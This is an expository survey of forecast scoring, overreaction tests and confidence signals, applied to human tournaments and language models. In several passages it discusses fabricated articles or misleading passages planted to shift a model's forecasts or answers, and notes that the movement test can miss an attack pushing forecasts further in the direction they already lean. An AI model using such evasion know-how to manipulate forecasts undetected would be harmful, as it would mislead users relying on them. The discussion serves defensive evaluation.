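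The simulation is strong evidence against telling everyone to update less, but it provides little evidence about overreaction to individual reports. Because the updates add up, the simulated last forecast equals the first forecast plus the chosen factor times the total change between the first and last real forecasts, except in cases that hit 0% or 100%. If a person jumps from 25% to 45% on a false alarm and then returns to 25%, the total change is zero, so the simulated last forecast is 25% whatever the factor. The simulation is therefore consistent with another test in the same paper, in which forecasts moved too much on average relative to their initial uncertainty.

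The link between update size and accuracy also depended on the kind of question. Of the questions that had a clear status quo, about 73% asked whether something would happen by a deadline, and it did not happen. On these questions, a forecaster who starts with a low probability and gradually lowers it as the deadline approaches will make small updates and score well. The link was clear on these questions, with a coefficient of 0.087. On the remaining questions the coefficient was 0.028, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them. There is little evidence for Atanasov and colleagues' argument that their results would hold if more of the questions had ended in change. They acknowledge that the results may not carry over to fields where news arrives in a few decisive steps, such as clinical drug trials.

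The best evidence that update size affects accuracy comes from the project's training, because the project assigned it at random. The training took about an hour and taught people to start from base rates, combine conflicting sources and update on new information, but it did not advise them to make small updates. Trained forecasters still made 12% smaller updates and were more accurate. A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, attributed 29% of the training's effect on accuracy to smaller updates, with a confidence interval from 9% to 55%. It attributed 17% to more frequent updates, but that interval included zero.

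The 29% is weaker evidence than the random assignment suggests, because the project randomized the training but not the size of people's updates. If training taught people to begin from a sensible base rate, their first forecasts would improve, and they would then make smaller updates and earn better scores without either causing the other. A mediation analysis would still attribute part of that improvement to update size. Atanasov and colleagues warn against simply advising forecasters to make small updates, and their simulation supports the warning. A direct test would randomly assign people limits on how far they could move their forecasts, which the tournament did not do.

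### What training and teamwork did to calibration and resolution

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* by Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), an earlier paper on the project's first two years, reports how training and teamwork affected the two Brier terms. The project randomly assigned people to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams whose members shared articles and criticized each other's reasoning. At the end of the first year, it placed the top 2% of forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, in their own teams.

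Training improved calibration and resolution in both years. The evidence was much stronger for resolution (p below 0.001 each year) than for calibration, where the effect only just reached statistical significance. Teamwork improved resolution in both years and calibration in the second. Superforecasters did better on both measures than trained people in ordinary teams, but the project had selected them for their past scores, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of working together.

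The superforecasters' advantage was already large at the start of a question. In the second year, on questions open for at least a month, their first-week forecasts scored 0.25, about the same as untrained individuals' last-week forecasts, which scored 0.26. They also made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone.

Calibration was good overall and worst at the top of the scale, partly because people left old forecasts in place. When someone stated 100% in the first fifth of the period a question was open, the predicted outcome occurred only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. A correction based only on the stated number would treat these two groups alike, as it did with the reversed and untouched forecasts in the constructed case, but here the date of the forecast is enough to distinguish them.

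A sensible series of updates can score badly. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. A single result is almost no evidence of whether the updates were reasonable, so the project needed hundreds of questions.

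### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide the tournament's errors using three components that describe how a forecaster might have arrived at the forecasts, whereas Murphy's terms describe the pattern of forecasts and outcomes. Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. Information is the part of the variation in the forecasts that correlates with the outcomes, and noise is the part that does not.

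They illustrate the idea with a coin. The event is two heads in two fair tosses, so the base rate is 25%. An informed forecaster learns the first toss and says 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.125, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. A biased forecaster, who thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, says 60% after heads instead of 50%. This raises the score to 0.13, and all of the increase is in REL.

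A noisy forecaster hears the first toss and an unrelated toss, and believes that both count. This forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise, is wrong in a quarter of the rounds, and scores 0.25. The event happens in half of the rounds where the forecast is 100% and in one sixth of the others. Murphy's formulas give a REL of 0.083, up from zero, and a RES of 0.021, down from 0.0625. Two thirds of the increase in the score comes from miscalibration and one third from lost resolution. The forecaster still knows the result of the first toss, and the information component is unchanged. Resolution can therefore fall when a forecaster loses no information and only adds an irrelevant signal.

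The full model assumes that every relevant signal about an event adds up to a single number Z*, with a normal distribution and a variance of 1, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of that number, Z, and

bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − information

stated probability = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

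where Φ converts a value on the normal scale into a probability. The last line assumes that forecasters do not know about their own bias and noise. Without this assumption the data could not identify the components. People who knew that their sources were unreliable, and moderated their forecasts by the right amount, would look exactly like people with less information and no noise.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before each outcome was known. The table shows how much each component contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score.

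| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0 | 6.4 | 16.9 |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

Noise reduction accounts for about half of the superforecasters' advantage and nearly all of the benefit of training individuals. Satopää and colleagues therefore attribute the superforecasters' success more to consistent judgment than to unusually good readings of the news. Earlier accounts had credited superforecasters with finding subtle clues or ignoring misleading ones.

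As the coin example shows, reducing noise improves resolution as well as calibration, so people can separate likely from unlikely events better without learning anything new about them. This is how training could improve resolution, as Mellers and colleagues found, even though in the model training gives no extra information to people working alone.

The percentages depend on the model, which fits the data imperfectly. For untrained individuals in the last comparison, its estimates imply a Brier score of about 0.25, but the actual score was 0.19. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise component could include systematic errors the model omits. They tested the model on simulated data and under violations of its assumptions, and it recovered the true values reasonably well.

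They also ran a small experiment in which some of the evidence was false. People watched computer programs play a repeated game in which each player either cooperates or defects, and then predicted the programs' behavior. For one group, the experimenters altered a few of the recorded moves at random, in either direction. For another, they only changed cooperation into defection. The random errors appeared as noise in the model's estimates, and the one-sided errors appeared as bias. This was a pilot study of the method, and the experimenters weren't trying to make participants predict a particular wrong answer.

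The model fits less well when an attacker chooses false evidence to contradict the truth, because noise must be independent of the outcome and such evidence is not. In the constructed case, where half of the events happened, reversing a random share s of the forecasts multiplies the covariance between Z and Z* by 1 − 2s. When s is above one half, the covariance is negative, but the model allows only values from 0 to 1 for information, so it cannot describe the reversed forecaster, whose forecasts consistently point the wrong way.

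Averaging is also a weaker defense against planted evidence than against ordinary noise. In a later study, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that a simple average of many people's forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Different people's mistakes tend to cancel out, but if everyone believes the same fabricated article, their errors point in the same direction and remain in the average.

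### The same model applied to language models

Satopää and Tetlock, two of the model's original developers, have since helped apply it to AI forecasters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained five versions of the open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B on about 7,000 questions about news events whose outcomes were known. Each version had a different scoring rule as its reward, and all five rules favor honest probabilities, as the Brier score does.

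On 965 new questions, two of the versions had almost the same Brier score. The version trained on the Brier score got 0.1648, and the one trained on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome got 0.1653, compared with 0.1861 before training. Each improved by about 10% in total, but for different reasons. More information contributed 3.7 percentage points for the Brier-trained version and 1.3 for the log-trained one, while less noise contributed 0.4 for the Brier-trained version and 2.6 for the log-trained one.

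Reduced bias contributed the most for both, at about 6 points, whereas reduced noise contributed the most for the human superforecasters. This contrast is only suggestive, because the human figures compare groups of people and the model figures compare a model before and after training.

Turtel and colleagues then trained each of the two versions three times to see how much the results depended on chance. The average AUROC was 0.7395 for both, but the Brier-trained versions still had more information and more noise. A better-informed system can therefore have the same AUROC as another if it is also noisier. This matters to developers because averaging repeated forecasts from the same system can remove some of its noise but cannot add information the system lacks.

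More news can also add noise. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) gave models either the latest news item on a question or all the items in order. Seeing all the items did not bring the models' updates closer to those of human forecasters, and the models often changed their forecasts when the humans did not. The paper calls these updates spurious, but the human forecasts it used for comparison may have been too slow to change.

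## Detecting overreaction before outcomes are known

A large update may be a mistake or the correction of an earlier one, so the size of the tournament's updates could not show whether people overreacted to the news. Scoring the forecasts helps only once the outcomes are known, which can take months or years. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives a test that needs only the forecasts. It compares how far someone's probabilities move with how much more certain the person becomes. A forecaster who keeps making large changes without getting closer to 0% or 100% is probably reacting to news that does not matter.

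### Why movement should match the fall in uncertainty

A Bayesian revises probabilities by exactly the amount the evidence warrants. They cannot expect tomorrow's forecast to be higher than today's, because that expectation would be a reason to raise today's. The next forecast may be higher or lower, but its average over everything that might happen equals the current one.

Suppose a forecast changes from p to q. Its movement is the squared change, (q − p)². Its uncertainty is p(1 − p) before the change and q(1 − q) after it. This is the same formula as UNC, applied to a single forecast, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. Subtracting the fall in uncertainty from the movement gives

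(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The forecaster already knows p, and q averages p, so the right-hand side averages zero. For a Bayesian, expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step, and summing the steps gives the same equality for a whole series of forecasts. This holds for any kind of evidence, provided the forecaster is right about how often each piece of evidence occurs.

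The right-hand side is positive when a forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. Excess movement therefore means that forecasts return towards 50% more than they should, as happens when someone overreacts to one report and later has to reverse part of the change.

### One path and many paths

The sequence 25%, 45%, 9% has a movement of 0.20² + 0.36² = 0.1696. Uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to 0.0819, a reduction of 0.1056, so the forecaster moved about 1.6 times as much as that reduction would justify on average. If the event then doesn't happen, the last step from 9% to 0% brings total movement to 0.1777, which is less than the total fall in uncertainty of 0.1875, so the excess disappears. If the event does happen, the jump to 100% raises total movement to 0.998.

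A rational observer also produces paths that look wrong. For example, an observer watching two fair coin tosses starts with a 25% forecast that both will be heads. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0% and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. Each case occurs half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals the initial uncertainty, although no single path has that value.

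A single forecast path is evidence of overreaction only if its movement is extreme. Augenblick and Rabin's general bound implies that a Bayesian who starts at 25% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.35. That would take about 18 swings as large as the one from 45% to 9%. No single path moves too little to be rational. For example, if a candidate wins unless he makes a gaffe before election day, a rational forecast can rise to 100% in tiny daily steps with almost no total movement.

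Over many paths, chance differences between movement and the fall in uncertainty cancel out, so an ordinary statistical test can check whether the average excess movement is zero. Augenblick and Rabin advise using the test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. They also report the ratio of average movement to the average fall in uncertainty. A Bayesian's ratio is 1 in the long run, and a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

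### Volunteers, a baseball algorithm and a betting market

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three sets of forecasts.

| Source of forecasts | Events | Probabilities recorded | Movement divided by fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment volunteers | 291 | 593,218 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, a baseball statistics site | 11,753 | 926,083 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting exchange | 286,257 | 7,422,530 | 1.05 |

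The 3,408 volunteers moved their forecasts too much, and this tendency was fairly stable in individuals. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first and second halves of the year had a correlation of 0.71. These figures treat each known outcome as a final forecast of 0% or 100%. The ratio was 1.32 without that final step, when calculated only from what was available before the outcomes were known.

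Careless reporting can also produce excess movement. If each reported number contains a random error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the movement at every step and leave the fall in uncertainty about the same. To explain all of the volunteers' excess movement, the errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points for beliefs near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. If people's actual opinions fluctuated that much at random, that would be a fault in their updating, and the test should detect it.

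FanGraphs estimates a team's chance of winning after each play from the results of similar situations in past games. Its forecasts moved about 7% too little, possibly because baseball had changed over the ten years of games used for the estimates. If teams with a certain lead used to win 90% of the time and now always win, the estimate of their chances will be too low until the game ends.

On Betfair, the price of a bet implies a probability. The market's ratio was close to 1, and it fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. A later study of the same market found that this ratio averages too much movement early in games with too little near the end.

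### Weak and strong evidence

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) began with a laboratory experiment in which the correct probability was known. A computer chose a green or a purple deck with equal probability, drew a card, and showed its suit to the participant, who then stated the chance that the deck was green. The decks contained diamonds and spades in mirrored proportions. If diamonds made up 52% of the green deck and 48% of the purple deck, drawing a diamond made green 52% likely. The 500 participants saw cards that gave evidence of 16 different strengths, with correct answers from about 50.5% to 95%, and could win more money by reporting honestly.

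They overreacted when the correct answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. According to the fitted curve, a card that should have moved them from 50% to 52% moved them to about 53%, and one that should have moved them to 90% moved them only to about 83%. The first error is small in percentage points, but it means they treated the card as about 1.6 times as strong as it was. For the weakest cards, the factor was about two.

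Augenblick and colleagues attribute both errors to imprecise perception. People cannot judge exactly how strong a piece of evidence is, so they rely partly on how strong evidence usually is. This makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. If p is the correct probability after seeing the card, in favor of the deck it points to, the formula is

true strength S = ln(p / (1 − p))

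perceived strength = k × S^β

The estimates were β = 0.76 and k = 0.88. If β were 1, people would misjudge all evidence by the same factor. Participants who did worse on a short reasoning test made larger errors of both kinds, as the explanation predicts. A dislike of answering "50%" does not explain the overreaction, because 69 of the 72 people who saw an uninformative card gave that answer.

The movement test could not have found either error here because everyone started at 50%. At that starting point, 2p − 1 is zero, so movement equals the fall in uncertainty no matter how badly people update. Augenblick and colleagues could measure the errors only because they knew the right answers.

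The researchers did not know the correct probabilities for markets, so they used the movement test and gauged the strength of the news by the time left. Bettors usually learn less about the winner from a goal in the first minutes of a match than from one near the end. The researchers divided more than 20,000 games in five sports into 24 periods and plotted average movement against the average fall in uncertainty. Bayesian prices would give a line through zero with a slope of 1. The actual slopes ranged from 0.81 to 0.95, and all five lines started above zero, so prices moved too much when bettors were learning little and too little when they were learning a lot.

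Options on the S&P 500, contracts whose value depends on the stock index at a fixed date, showed the same pattern between 1996 and 2018. The slope was 0.73 after adjusting for investors' aversion to risk, and prices moved too much until about ten trading days before the contracts expired. Constant random noise in prices would raise the fitted line but not flatten it. The experiment is better evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the time left before expiry is only a rough guide to the strength of a given piece of news.

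### How language models update on genuine evidence

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the movement test to five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model searched for the best candidate in a large set, such as the best combination of ingredients for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it chose a small batch of experiments and received the real measured results. The models did not state probabilities, so another language model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they gave to each ingredient being part of the best candidate.

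All five models changed their beliefs too much at every step, whether the prompt gave the chemical names, replaced them with generic labels, or disguised the task as a choice among everyday objects. The first update, when the models replaced their initial expectations with the first results, was about three times as large as later ones.

Because the estimates of the models' beliefs were noisy, Akke and colleagues had to separate overreaction from measurement error. When one estimate is too high by chance, the change leading up to it is too large and the next change tends to go the other way. They estimated the noise from this pattern and subtracted it. For a simulated rational agent with noisy estimates, the excess was 0.024 before the correction and about zero after it. A model that overreacts and then reverses itself produces the same pattern, so the correction may also have removed some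 real overreaction.

Akke and colleagues checked separately whether the beliefs were accurate. The AUROC was about 0.6, so the models ranked good ingredients only slightly above bad ones. The ECE was about 0.29, which they interpret as overconfidence in the models or in the judge that read their reasoning. The ECE is hard to interpret because the beliefs were about whether an ingredient belonged to the single best candidate, while the check counted the top third of ingredients as good. With 20 options, the beliefs average 5% but about a third of the options count as good, so even sensible beliefs would have a large ECE.

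*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* reports that models tend to underreact to news. Its benchmark, EvolveCast, matches news items to 203 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, giving 1,613 pairs. Six open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters made one forecast as of the day the question opened and another as of the day the news item appeared, with its headline in the prompt. The paper compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in Metaculus's crowd forecast between the same dates.

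The models' changes were mostly too small by this standard, and their direction matched the crowd's only 21% to 35% of the time. Guessing at random among "up", "down" and "unchanged" would match a third of the time. Producing numbers accounted for some of the difficulty. When the prompt asked only for the direction, one model with 8 billion parameters matched the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 34% when the direction was inferred from the model's two probabilities.

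The evidence that the models underreacted is weaker than the evidence that they often moved in the wrong direction. By the second date, the crowd had seen all the news since the question opened, while the model had seen one headline, so a smaller change from the model may have been appropriate. The paper also rescales the crowd's probabilities, so that a rise from 50% to 80% becomes a rise of about 16 points, which makes the sizes of the changes hard to compare.

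In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) controlled the evidence more closely. They used intensive-care records from 2,000 patients and asked the model Qwen3-8B to estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They then kept its previous estimate fixed and made the patient's breathing measurements better or worse by three different amounts.

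| Change in the measurements | Average change in estimated risk after worsening | Average change after improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | +16 points | −12 points |
| Moderate | +31 points | −19 points |
| Strong | +45 points | −26 points |

The estimates almost always rose after worsening measurements, usually fell after improving ones, and hardly changed when the new information was neutral or repeated. Some of the asymmetry arises because a low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, so Zeng and Zhang divided each change in the estimate by the room available. After this adjustment, the asymmetry reversed slightly for subtle changes in the measurements, but the model still reacted more to worsening than to improvement when the changes were moderate or strong. This stronger reaction is not necessarily a mistake, because the study does not establish how much each change should alter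 the estimated risk, and a sharp deterioration may be more informative than an improvement of the same size.

In another test, the researchers kept the patient's current measurements fixed and changed the previous estimate in the prompt from 10% to 90%. The model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points. A Bayesian might rely even more heavily on an earlier estimate that reflected information missing from the current record, but these invented numbers added no information and should have had no effect. Because the model could not distinguish them from real estimates, the test shows that a false estimate can carry over into later ones, but not how much weight a genuine one deserves.

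Qwen3-8B reacted sensibly to new measurements but was still not good at telling which patients were at risk. Its AUROC was 0.545 when it saw only the current record and 0.541 when it also saw its own previous estimate. The corresponding Brier scores were 0.281 and 0.284, both worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%. Seeing the previous estimate increased the average error in all eight models, but AUROC fell in only six and rose slightly in the other two.

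A fourth study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), also found updates that were too small. It tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. The study measured how much more probability a model assigned to a phrase such as "I prefer reading social observers" if the speaker's favorite author was Jane Austen than if it was Shakespeare. Bayes' theorem then determines how far the phrase should shift the model's odds between the two authors. In the models reported in detail, the actual shifts averaged only 30% to 48% of the required size, and larger models generally came closer to it.

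Measurement error may explain part of the conflict between these studies. Noise in the estimated beliefs inflates movement, making a model appear to overreact. Noise in the estimated strength of the evidence flattens the line that Imran and colleagues fitted, making a model appear to underreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for noise, but Imran and colleagues did not.

The two studies also used different models and tasks. The biochemical study gave large recent models a series of results directly relevant to their choice, while EvolveCast gave much smaller models a headline that might hardly matter. People tend to overweight weak evidence, and a few experiments in a huge search space and a single headline are both fairly weak, so the strength of the evidence alone does not reconcile the two findings. For current models the biochemical study is the better guide, although it covers one kind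 of task and relies on another model's reading of the tested models' reasoning. None of the four studies tested both small models like EvolveCast's and large ones like those in the biochemical study, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of the task.

### What the test misses about calibration and resolution

Without outcomes, the movement test can miss severe miscalibration. Suppose the exaggerating forecaster starts every question at 50% and then moves to 95% or 5%, when 80% or 20% would be right. Movement is 0.45² = 0.2025, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.0475, so the forecaster passes the test.

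The test also does not measure whether forecasts rank events correctly. Replacing every probability p in a series with 1 − p leaves the squared changes and the values of p(1 − p) the same. A forecaster with an AUROC of 0.80 therefore gets the same result as a reversed one with an AUROC of 0.20. A forecaster who ignores all news and never changes a forecast also passes, because both movement and the fall in uncertainty are zero.

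Adding the outcomes as final forecasts makes it possible to detect both the exaggerating and the reversed forecaster. The average movement in the last step is then the Brier score of the forecasts made just before the outcomes, which for a calibrated forecaster equals the average of p(1 − p). The exaggerating forecaster's Brier score is 0.1825 and its average p(1 − p) is 0.0475, an excess of 0.135. The reversed forecaster's excess is 0.52 − 0.16 = 0.36. But once the outcomes are known, a developer can measure REL, RES and AUROC directly.

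The test can also detect a loss of resolution that REL and ECE would not reveal. Augenblick and Rabin describe a forecaster who forgets everything except the latest clue. Suppose each clue points to the right answer 75% of the time, and this forecaster states 75% or 25% accordingly. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but after the first clue they keep switching between the two values. The average movement is 0.094 per clue with no fall in uncertainty, so the test detects excess movement. After three clues, RES is 0.0625, compared with 0.129 for someone who remembers all three.

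Excess movement alone does not show whether a forecaster overweights new evidence or forgets old evidence. Recalibration may correct the overweighting, but it cannot restore forgotten evidence.

The result depends on which way misleading evidence moves the forecast. If a fabricated article moves a forecast from 80% to 20%, movement is 0.36 and uncertainty does not change, so all 0.36 counts as excess. If the article moves a forecast from 60% to 90%, movement is 0.09 but uncertainty falls by 0.15, so the forecaster appears to have underreacted. The excess appears only if the forecast later returns to 60%. A developer who ran the test on a live system could therefore miss an attack that moved forecasts further in the direction they already leaned.

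## Confidence signals with similar calibration error and unequal resolution

Misleading evidence can do more harm to a model's confidence if that confidence was informative before the attack. A language model's confidence signals can have similar ECE but very different resolution on the same questions. A developer who picks the signal with the lowest ECE may therefore pick one that has little resolution even before an attack.

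### Three signals on the same questions

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compares three confidence signals in five Qwen2.5 models, which are small open-weight models from 2024 with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models answered questions from six sets, three about facts and three in mathematics.

- Stated confidence: the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the researchers converted each label to a fixed probability.
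- Internal probe: a simple classifier read the model's internal activations after it had processed the question but before it began to answer. The researchers trained the classifier to predict whether repeated answers would disagree, not whether they would be correct.
- Agreement: the model answered each question ten times with some randomness, and the signal measured how far the answers agreed in meaning.

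All three signals were available for 842 test questions. The models answered 28% of these correctly, so UNC is about 0.202 for every signal.

| Signal | ECE | REL | RES | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking the signals by ECE exactly reverses their ranking by Brier score. Agreement has nearly twice the ECE of stated confidence but also twice the RES, and the increase in RES (0.032) is about five times the increase in REL (0.006). Perfect recalibration would improve the Brier score of stated confidence only to about 0.170. The main drawback of agreement is that it takes about ten times as much computation.

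Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set behind the table, stated confidence never rose above 50%. If a model is right 28% of the time, a score that switches at random between 23% and 33% has an ECE of only 0.05, although it contains no information about which answers are right.

When Ghosh and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, 87% of the responses were 90 or higher. The researchers appear to have obtained the lower scores in the table by recalibrating separately for each combination of model and question set, which moves an uninformative score towards the accuracy of that combination.

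This recalibration can also create resolution in the pooled results. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right on an easy set and 10 of 100 on a hard one, and recalibration sets the confidence of every answer to the accuracy of its set. ECE is then zero, RES is 0.04 and AUROC is 0.74, even though the score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones within either set. In the table, the RES of stated confidence is below 0.04. Recalibration also raised the rank correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute mostly to differences in difficulty between the combinations. All three signals would benefit in the same way, so the advantage of agreement within a single question set may be more than twofold.

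Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. The number from 0 to 100 had a rank correlation of only 0.13 with the five labels. In a third format, the models could answer or pass, scoring one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above two thirds, but the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

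Ghosh and colleagues preregistered five hypotheses. The results falsified two, failed to support a third and partly supported a fourth. The fifth could not be tested. One of the falsified hypotheses was that agreement would have the best ECE and stated confidence the worst. In the preregistered comparison, which used a different set of questions for each signal, all three signals had an ECE of about 0.04, with no statistically clear difference. The twofold difference in RES was not among the hypotheses, and it comes from one family of small models and only 10 of the 30 combinations tested.

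### Confidence that hardly varies

Models that answer questions about images show a more extreme version of the same problem. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous (2026) tested the Qwen2-VL family on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. Ferdous gave the models every photograph in its original form and in 18 degraded versions, with faults such as blur or poor light. The 2-billion-parameter model was right about 90% of the time and almost always stated a confidence of about 90%.

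The model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011, better than the 0.053 for the average probability of its answer tokens. But the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.56, barely above chance, while token probability reached 0.95 on the same answers. The difference remained in a larger model with 7 billion parameters, where AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.98 for token probability. A user who accepted only the 80% of the larger model's answers with the highest token probability would have seen almost no errors.

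A nearly constant confidence is calibrated only when accuracy happens to match it. In a companion study, *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Ferdous found that the 2-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. In very dark images, its accuracy fell to 22% and the ECE of its stated confidence rose to 0.65. Scoring may explain part of the fall in accuracy, because *Bigger or Cheaper?*, which also credits correct answers in the wrong format, reports 60% for the same model at the same darkness level. Stated confidence would still be far too high at 60% accuracy.

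Recalibrating on clean images made this failure worse. The fitted temperature lowered ECE on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002 but raised it on the darkest images from 0.650 to 0.756. Token probability was also of little use on dark images, where its AUROC of 0.62 was not statistically distinguishable from chance. Darkness removes evidence without pointing to a false answer, but these results show how accuracy can collapse while a model's stated confidence stays the same.

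The language model Gemma 3 4B also gave nearly constant confidence, but on harder questions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), it gave the highest confidence on 97.7% of questions and was right on 57%. Its AUROC of 0.55 nearly matched that of the small Qwen2-VL model, but its ECE must have been far higher. Neither model's stated confidence did much to separate right answers from wrong ones, and Qwen2-VL's looked calibrated only because the questions were easy enough for its accuracy to be close to its confidence.

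### Scores that depend only on the question

A signal can also do well on AUROC and RES without using any information about the answer it rates. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Calibration Is Not Enough* with a simulation of 100,000 questions. Each question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ten answers, each with a probability 1 − d of being correct. One score gave all ten answers to a question the same value, 1 − d.

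This difficulty score had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Its RES is the variance of 1 − d, which is 1/12, or about 0.083, higher than that of any signal in Ghosh and colleagues' table. Yet the score cannot help a user choose between a right and a wrong answer that a model gives to the same question. AUROC can be used to detect a constant score, but not this problem.

Ghosh and colleagues' probe is an actual example of this kind of signal, because it reads the model's state before the model writes anything. It still had a higher RES than stated confidence. In 9 of 11 combinations with factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

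Difficulty scores are useful for deciding which questions to send to a person, but much less useful when a misleading passage or an insistent user changes the model's answer without changing the question. If an easy question has a score of 0.9 and that score depends only on the question, it stays at 0.9 even when a passage turns the right answer into a wrong one. Testing on clean questions would not reveal this weakness, even if the AUROC were high.

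Xia and colleagues propose checking whether confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes. The check requires several answers to each question, but not knowledge of which are correct. The difficulty score gets zero on this check. When they tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 language models, most gave fairly similar confidence to answers with different meanings.

### Forecasts of prediction-market questions

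A model that forecasts an event has no answer to rate, so the problem with difficulty scores does not arise. Two studies from 2026 measured Murphy's terms for versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus on questions from Polymarket, an online prediction market. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* gave the model only the question text, and its decomposition does not specify the version of Opus. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) let Claude Opus 4.6 read the market's description and price history but not search the web. They ran it in five arrangements, and the table shows three of them.

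| What the model could read | Questions | REL | RES | UNC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only, resolved by the end of 2024 | about 1,500 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| Question only, resolved from 30 June 2025 | about 1,500 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |
| Description and prices, three steps in sequence | 100 | 0.013 | 0.109 | 0.249 | 0.153 |
| Description and prices, average of three separate forecasts | 100 | 0.020 | 0.110 | 0.249 | 0.159 |
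| Description and prices, three copies revising towards agreement | 100 | 0.026 | 0.094 | 0.249 | 0.181 |

Resolution on the later events was 16% of UNC with only the question. With market prices, it was between 38% and 45% across the five arrangements. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but most of the extra resolution probably came from the traders. The market price alone had a Brier score of 0.152, and none of the arrangements had a lower score.

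In the two question-only rows, the Brier score improved on the later events, but RES fell by 0.014, or almost 30%. The improvement came from lower UNC and better calibration. The training data may have included the outcomes of some earlier events, which would explain why the model separated those events better.

Small samples make the REL figures in the last three rows hard to interpret. With ten bins of about ten questions each, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with similar resolution would show a REL of about 0.014 by chance, slightly more than the best arrangement's 0.013. Chance also inflates RES. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov warn against interpreting the exact distances between arrangements, and none of the differences in Brier score remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

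*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists Murphy terms beside the names of Claude, GPT and Gemini models. These values come from a simulation that used the model names as placeholders, so they are not measurements of those models.

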